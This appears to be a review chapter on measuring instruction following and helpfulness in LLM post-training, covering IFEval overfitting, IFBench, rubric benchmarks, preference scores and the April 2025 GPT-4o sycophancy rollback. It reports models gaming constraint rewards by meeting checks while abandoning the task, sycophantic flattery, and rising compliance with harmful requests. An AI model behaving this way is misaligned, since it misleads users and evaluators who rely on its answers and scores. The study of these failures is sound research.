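The training data and the IFEval test can share the same 25 types of constraint. Removing IFEval's prompts from the training data doesn't prevent this, because a developer can attach the same types of constraint to other tasks. A model may then be trained on these 25 types thousands of times without getting better at reading an unfamiliar constraint and planning an answer around it.

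### Evidence of overfitting

To test for this, Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), which has 52 new constraints. One asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another for a keyword in a particular sentence. They kept the test out of development and then ran it on the model from each stage of Tülu 3:

| Stage | 8B: IFEval | 8B: IFEval-OOD | 70B: IFEval | 70B: IFEval-OOD |
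|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 | 82.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 | 82.6 | 26.4 |
| RLVR | 82.4 | 24.3 | 83.2 | 27.8 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval. The gap of more than 50 points is by itself weak evidence of overfitting, because many of the new constraints are harder. For example, one requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

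Their trial with the instruction data is more convincing. Removing the prompts built from descriptions of people lowered the SFT model's IFEval score by 19 points. On IFEval-OOD, the score rose slightly, from 17.6 to 18.0, so those prompts helped only with the constraint types they contained.

Later stages transferred somewhat better. DPO added 6.3 points to the smaller model's score on the new constraints, and RLVR added 0.4. The table shows small gains after RLVR at both sizes, although *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that Tülu 3 got worse on unseen constraints after that stage.

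### IFBench and more varied training

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a larger test of the same kind, with 300 prompts and 58 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The underlying requests come from WildChat users, and people checked that each request made sense with its constraint. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval.

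The team also wrote 29 training constraints, called IFTrain, that don't overlap with those in IFBench. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model on these and IFEval's constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Constraint training can therefore improve performance on types of constraints the model wasn't trained on.

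More varied training constraints generally helped. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included 1 to 20 worked at least as well as training on 1 to 20 alone. So part of what a model learns is tied to the particular numbers in its training prompts, and developers can reduce this by varying them.

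*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a similar result. Selecting a smaller set of better examples improved results on knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where the full dataset did best. The paper's explanation is that precise instruction following depends more on covering many kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example.

Reinforcement learning also beat DPO when both used the same prompts and checks, but mostly on familiar constraints. The Tülu 3 DPO model scored 89.7 on IFEval after reinforcement learning and 79.7 after more DPO. On IFBench, it scored 30.6 and 29.3, a difference of four prompts out of 300.

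Olmo 3.1 Think is a later case with larger gains. It differs from Olmo 3 Think in having a longer reinforcement-learning run, which added more than 4 points on IFEval and more than 20 on IFBench. Ettinger and colleagues report final scores of 93.8 and 68.1, compared with 86.5 and 37.3 for Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size. IFEval had little room left for improvement, so most of the gain appeared only on IFBench. The run also trained the model on maths, code and chat, so constraint training may not explain the whole gain.

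### When the constraint crowds out the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained model sometimes met the constraints without doing the task. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price. After constraint training, the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its GSM8K score fell by only about a point.

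In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff between following constraints and answer quality in five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on how well it served the request with the constraint removed. Constraint training raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0.

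Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will be worse than an ordinary summary, and a judge that isn't shown the constraint will mark it down for doing what the user asked. But this can't explain all of the drop, because the model's quality rating fell by 1.3 points even where it met the constraint both before and after training. In one example, the prompt asked what a piece of code does and banned using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound explanation within the limit, but after training it answered only "config".

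The same thing happened in other projects. When Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on IFTrain in *LIFT*, its IFBench score rose by 16 points, but the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company building a model for its own staff, reports that rewards rose while answers became shorter and less useful. When the company tried DPO on the same data, the answers grew about 1.5 times longer but didn't follow constraints any better.

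Published models also show signs of the problem. In three pairs of Olmo 3 models, Yoon and colleagues found that the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. Current frontier models that met the most constraints also tended to get lower quality ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request was rated 9.3 out of 10 with no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which was rated 2.0 even though IFBench would count it as a success.

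### Rewarding the answer as well

One remedy is to add a reward for quality. Pyatkin and colleagues had a reward model score every answer that met at least one constraint. Answers above a set score gained 1 point, and the others lost half a point. This kept the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score at 31.6, close to where it started, but its IFBench score reached only 30.

Yoon and colleagues look for the missing part of the reward with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

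log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The first term on the right reflects whether the answer meets the constraints, and the checking program stands in for it. The second term is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without constraints, and the ordinary reward does not include it. The last term is the same for every answer.

Rewarding that likelihood directly encourages repetition, because repetitive text is highly predictable. In one test, answers more than tripled in length and their quality rating halved. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, therefore gives a small bonus only when the likelihood falls within a range. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The two answers' average log-likelihoods per token, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits.

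Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9. A new answer that meets every constraint scores 1.1 if its value is −1.2, because that falls inside the range. If its value is −5, it scores 1 with no bonus, because it probably doesn't address the request. If its value is −0.4, it scores 0, because text that predictable is probably repetitive.

Across the five setups, CALIF raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 34.6 and kept quality at 4.6. This gain was less than half of the gain from rewarding constraints alone. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT, did worse. In the setup where Yoon and colleagues tried it, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality left an IFBench gain of only 0.8 points.

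The results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model are similar whichever method protects quality:

| Reward used in training | IFBench |
|---|---|
| None (DPO model) | 25.5 |
| Constraints only | 44.6 |
| Constraints and a reward model | 30 |
| Constraints and CALIF | 29.8 |
| Constraints and the model as its own judge | 28.1 |
| Constraints and a stronger LLM judge | 26.9 |

The first three figures come from Pyatkin and colleagues and the others from Yoon and colleagues, who used different training settings, so small differences mean little. But the four methods that protect quality score within about three points of one another and far below 44.6, which suggests that much of the constraint-only gain came from abandoning the task.

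### Checklists and rubrics

Many requirements have no program that can check them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, gives the example of not recommending shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. To cover such cases, newer tests break a request into a checklist, or rubric, of yes-or-no questions, and an LLM judge answers them. Since the questions can also ask about the content of the answer, these tests measure some of both senses of instruction following:

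| Test | Prompts | Requirements per prompt | Checked by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 1–3 | Code | Literal constraints |
| IFBench | 300 | 1–2 | Code | Literal constraints |
| InFoBench | 500 | 4.5 on average | LLM judge | Constraints and content |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | About 4 | Code and GPT-4 | Constraints and content |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 6–10 on average | LLM judge | Constraints and content |
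| LIFT-Bench | 784 | Up to 80 | Code and LLM judge | Constraints and content |

As in IFEval, one score is the share of requirements met and another is the share of answers that meet all of them. The two scores differ widely when checklists are long. On the single-request part of AdvancedIF, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model met 70% of the requirements, but only 28% of its answers met every requirement.

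These tests can show when a model has learned little beyond satisfying the checks. In the trial by Goldstein and colleagues, training on IFTrain lowered the AdvancedIF score from 39.2 to 37.4. Yoon and colleagues used nine rubric-based measures to compare models before and after constraint training in five setups. The models improved in only 14 of the 45 comparisons, versus 40 of 45 with CALIF.

Using a judge widens coverage, but the judge can be wrong. For LIFT-Bench, Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with human ones and got an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Good rubrics also take work to write. Experts wrote the ones for AdvancedIF, whose training data is not public.

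Rubrics can also serve as rewards. *VerIF* (2025) describes training a model with code checks for some constraints and an LLM judge for others. The model scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 74.7 when trained without the judge and 76.2 when trained without the code checks. The judge's contribution is surprising, since code can check everything in IFEval. On CFBench, a rubric-based test, leaving out the judge lowered the score by 13 points, while leaving out the code checks did not lower it.

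*Rufus-Air* trained a model on 14,000 prompts with two to six checkable constraints and 13,000 conversations with rubrics, and rewarded an answer only if it met every requirement. The model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench and from 45.5 to 62.9 on AdvancedIF, so it did not get better at literal constraints by getting worse at everything else. *Rufus-Air* included only requirements that an answer had to meet. When it added desirable extras, about ten items per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant answers that tried to cover as many as possible.

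### Whether IFEval still separates strong models

IFEval can still identify a weak model, but it says little about the order of good ones. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for five models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
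| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 85.3 | 57.7 |

With 541 prompts, chance can move a score near 86% by about three points either way, so these five models are tied on IFEval. Their IFBench scores differ by up to 26 points, and the model with the lowest IFEval score has the highest IFBench score.

The top scores on IFEval leave almost no room for improvement. *Rufus-Air* scored 96.2 after a later training stage, which means it failed about 21 prompts. Some of those failures may be checking errors, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any instruction can be verified perfectly.

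IFBench still separates models, though scores have climbed quickly from below 50 in mid-2025. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, rates instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores. A model that answers "No. 0 1 2 3 4," gets full credit under this rating.

LIFT-Bench has models draft whole documents and scores both the content and how well they follow the constraints. When each constraint applies to one section, GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 out of 1. When every constraint applies to the whole document, it averages 0.71, and the best model, Kimi K3, averages 0.84. These harder tasks leave room for improvement, but it isn't clear what they measure. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, matches GPT-5.5's 0.71 on them, though it averages only 0.59 on the tasks with sections.

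## Judging whether these scores stand for general quality

Developers often present a high score for helpfulness or instruction following as evidence that a model is good in general. In early 2023 several open projects used preference comparisons to suggest that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

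### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitation models. They collected ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT, and trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

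Tests with correct answers gave a different picture. Training on this broad mixture brought no improvement in knowledge or coding, and it lowered scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia:

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Answers to all kinds of prompts | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions | 22 | 27 |

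ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation could therefore improve a particular ability when the data concentrated on it, but the broad data mostly taught style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the full training. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a model explained the difference between two reinforcement-learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

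Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so can mark a chatty answer wrong even when it contains the right fact. The crowdworkers' ratings stayed flat as the researchers added imitation data, but rose when the researchers started from a larger base model. The ratings therefore reflected real differences between base models, but not how far all of them were behind ChatGPT.

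### What a preference score might mean

One view is that an assistant's purpose is to satisfy users' preferences. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, call user preference "the ultimate test" of models built to serve people. Supporters can also point out that most requests from InstructGPT's customers had no answer key. Style can carry information too. For example, a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow.

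Critics think that preference scores reward presentation over substance. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. Its evidence is the private testing and unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues found at Arena, which can distort a ranking but don't show that voters reward persuasion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews better evidence from studies of length, confident tone and agreement, in which raters rewarded features they weren't asked to judge.

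A third position is that each score measures one dimension of quality and should be reported alongside tests of knowledge, maths, coding and safety. Huang and colleagues also hold this view, because they regard votes as only partial measurements of what people value. The Tülu 3 team worked this way, and its published scores show how the other dimensions changed when helpfulness improved.

### Tülu 3 405B at each stage

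Lambert and colleagues report these scores for their largest model after each stage of training:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
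| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter coding) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 19.4 points and the IFEval score by 2.6, but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 and the safety score by 2.2. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval and IFEval would have missed both losses. Knowledge and coding scores improved slightly, so DPO didn't cause a general decline in ability.

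Ai2 trained this model only once, with little tuning, because each run needed 256 GPUs. Nobody knows how much of the fall on MATH was chance. The smaller Tülu 3 models' MATH scores rose at the DPO stage, from 31.5 to 42.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 53.7 to 62.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one, so they don't support the idea that DPO usually harms maths.

The safety loss is better established because it appeared at all three sizes. After DPO, the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the middle one. The middle model's largest drop, from 93.7 to 69.0, was on Do Anything Now, a set of prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Bhalla and colleagues later traced some of the added compliance in models trained with DPO to particular preference pairs.

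RLVR more than reversed the loss on MATH, which is unsurprising because the team used only problems from MATH's training set at this stage. The team had dropped the GSM8K problems because the model already did so well on them, and the constraint prompts because they had helped little in early trials. The MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 training steps, and the team stopped at 75 steps for lack of compute. Targeted training fixed a specific weakness, but that isn't evidence that the model improved overall, and both coding scores fell by at least a point during the same stage.

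InstructGPT had already shown a similar trade-off in 2022, when preference training lowered its scores on reading comprehension and translation, a loss known as the "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues report that mixing the original training text back in recovered much of the loss but hardly changed how often contractors preferred the model's answers. The preference ratings were therefore nearly the same for a model that had lost some reading ability and one that had kept most of it. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

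### What goes into an average

Ai2 averages the first nine rows of the table, leaving out safety. This average rises from 76.3 after SFT to 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after RLVR. Each test counts for a ninth of the average, so the 19.4-point gain on AlpacaEval contributes about 2.2 of the 2.7 points that DPO added. Without AlpacaEval, DPO raises the average only from 82.1 to 82.6.

The choice of tests can also change which model comes first. The right-hand column below recalculates Ai2's averages without AlpacaEval:

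| Model | All nine tests | Without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 78.1 | 83.1 |

GPT-4o drops from first place to third. The right mixture depends on what someone wants the model to do, so neither column is the correct one.

Equal weights don't give the tests equal influence either. These four models' AlpacaEval scores range from 38.5 to 65.0, while their HumanEval scores range only from 94.6 to 97.0, so AlpacaEval affects their ranking much more. Coding also counts twice, since HumanEval+ applies stricter checks to the same problems as HumanEval.

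### Development tests and unseen tests

A team that chooses data and settings by their effect on a group of tests can overfit to those tests, even if no test question leaks into the training data. Lambert and colleagues therefore split their tests into a development set, which they used to make decisions, and an unseen set, whose results they looked at only after the models were finished. The unseen tests cover most of the same skills, but the team designed the prompts for them separately, to be closer to how people write to a chatbot.

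The table compares the changes from the SFT model to the final model on both kinds of test:

| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B: development | 8B: unseen | 70B: development | 70B: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBench-Hard, AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Maths (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
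| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Constraints (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

On average, the later stages also improved results on the unseen tests, with maths the main exception. Lambert and colleagues concede that they overfitted to MATH and suspect that formatting was the cause. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and caused scoring errors. The coding changes are less certain than they look because this part of BigCodeBench has only 148 problems. The smaller model's drop of 4.1 points amounts to six problems.

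The comparison with Meta's own post-training depends on which tests are used. Tülu 3 70B averaged 76.2 on the development tests and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 74.1, but on the unseen tests Llama led by 51.3 to 47.2. Overfitting may explain part of this reversal. The choice of tests explains another part, because Tülu's lead in development depended on AlpacaEval and safety, and the unseen group has no safety test. On the other ten development tests, Llama was slightly ahead, at 78.0 to 77.7. Lambert and colleagues also note that they don't know whether Meta used any of the "unseen" tests when it developed Llama.

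### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A broad set of tests can still miss a serious fault if none of them measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

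OpenAI's usual tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. The company decided to trust the users' approval over the testers' doubts.

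OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

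OpenAI suspects that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI also admits that good test results and user approval both failed to reveal the problem, which is easier to accept because the company had little to gain by saying so.

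The episode is evidence against using immediate approval to measure quality. It is weaker evidence against users' judgement in general, because feedback after the release helped OpenAI recognise the problem. People may like a flattering answer when they read it but think worse of the model after a weekend of such answers. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a release over sycophancy even when A/B results are good.

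### Whether people do better with what they prefer

Researchers can sometimes measure directly whether an answer helped. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. Participants first picked the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes per question and could use a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia.

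A skilled person may succeed with a bad plan, so the researchers estimated people's skill and the plans' difficulty together:

P(correct on the first try) = logistic(γ × (skill − difficulty))

Here γ measures how sharply success depends on skill, and each combination of question and plan has its own difficulty. If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 0.5 has a 62% chance of success when the difficulty is 0 and a 38% chance when it is 1. The researchers modelled solving time similarly, and counted the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful.

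The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o as a judge picked the more helpful plan for 59% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions. Six reward models picked it for between 51% and 60% of the maths questions and between 51% and 53% of the trivia questions.

In one question, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player made per game, given her total points over 15 games and her other shots in each game. Most people preferred a plan that began with totals for all the games, but 30% of those who used it answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who used the other plan, which began with her average points per game.

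These percentages probably understate how well people judge plans. Only about seven people used each plan, so the labels for which plan was more helpful contain errors, which pull agreement towards 50% even if people choose well. But in a second comparison, which doesn't depend on those labels, people were rarely more accurate or faster with the plan they had picked than with the one they had turned down.

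The researchers had checked all the plans by hand, so participants were usually choosing between two reasonable options. The result doesn't show that people would fail to recognise a bad plan. It also comes from questions with one correct answer, whereas the main purpose of a joke or a birthday poem may be to please someone. Balepur and colleagues agree that preferences still matter, and warn that optimising only for measured success could make models paternalistic.

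Participants tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. For trivia, those plans were also more helpful, but for maths the number of steps made no clear difference to how helpful they were.

### Preference scores and ability tests across models

In many comparisons across models, the ones people prefer also tend to be more capable. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.86 between 13 models' average task scores and their Arena ratings. A few tasks account for most of this correlation, and scores on one of them, which requires finding and combining facts from Wikipedia, have a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings. With so few models, the highest correlation among many tasks will be high partly by chance.

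A correlation like this is also of limited use to a developer, who needs to know whether a change that raises one model's preference score also improves its other abilities. Larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, including pleasing voters, so the scores can correlate across models even if such a change improves only the preference score.

Huang and colleagues collected data on both questions. They had ten AI agents post-train the same 30-billion-parameter Nvidia base model, then tested the results on 20 benchmarks and in blind votes like Arena's. Each agent next received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

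progress = 100 × (model − base) ÷ (Nvidia's version − base)

where "Nvidia's version" is the score of the model that Nvidia had post-trained from the same base. If the base model scores 20 and Nvidia's version 60, a score of 50 means progress of 75. A model's overall progress is the median over 12 benchmarks of ability and instruction following.

In the first round, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting the ratings for length and formatting. In the second round, it was 0.30. The changes between rounds had a correlation of −0.19, so models whose ratings rose more didn't tend to gain more on benchmarks. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the first does. The correlation between changes is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link, especially since benchmark progress changed by a median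 of only two points.

Ratings and benchmark progress can diverge. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, gained 172 rating points relative to Nvidia's version but only four points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Many of its earlier answers had been only a sentence or two, so the added length wasn't necessarily padding. The longer answers may have included information that users wanted but the benchmarks didn't measure.

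The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points while its benchmark progress fell by 18. Much of the fall came from formatting, since about 90% of its answers on one science test lacked the final line that the scoring program reads. However, its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, which the votes didn't reveal. The agents' instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and each agent did only one run, so the experiment can't show how often preference training has this effect.

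High scores for ability can also be a poor guide to general quality. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on a 2026 maths competition, compared with 21.7 for Nvidia's version with its reasoning switched off. Yet it came eighth of ten in the first round of votes. In 8.6% of its answers to voters, it reasoned for so long that it reached the length limit before giving a reply, and the site had to prompt it for one.

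Chat tests scored by an LLM judge predicted the votes best. WildBench, which uses real users' requests, correlated with the human ratings at 0.95 in the first round and 0.79 in the second. The maths competition correlated at only 0.10 in the first round. A developer who can't afford live voting could use WildBench to estimate how people will rate a model, but would still have to test maths and safety separately.
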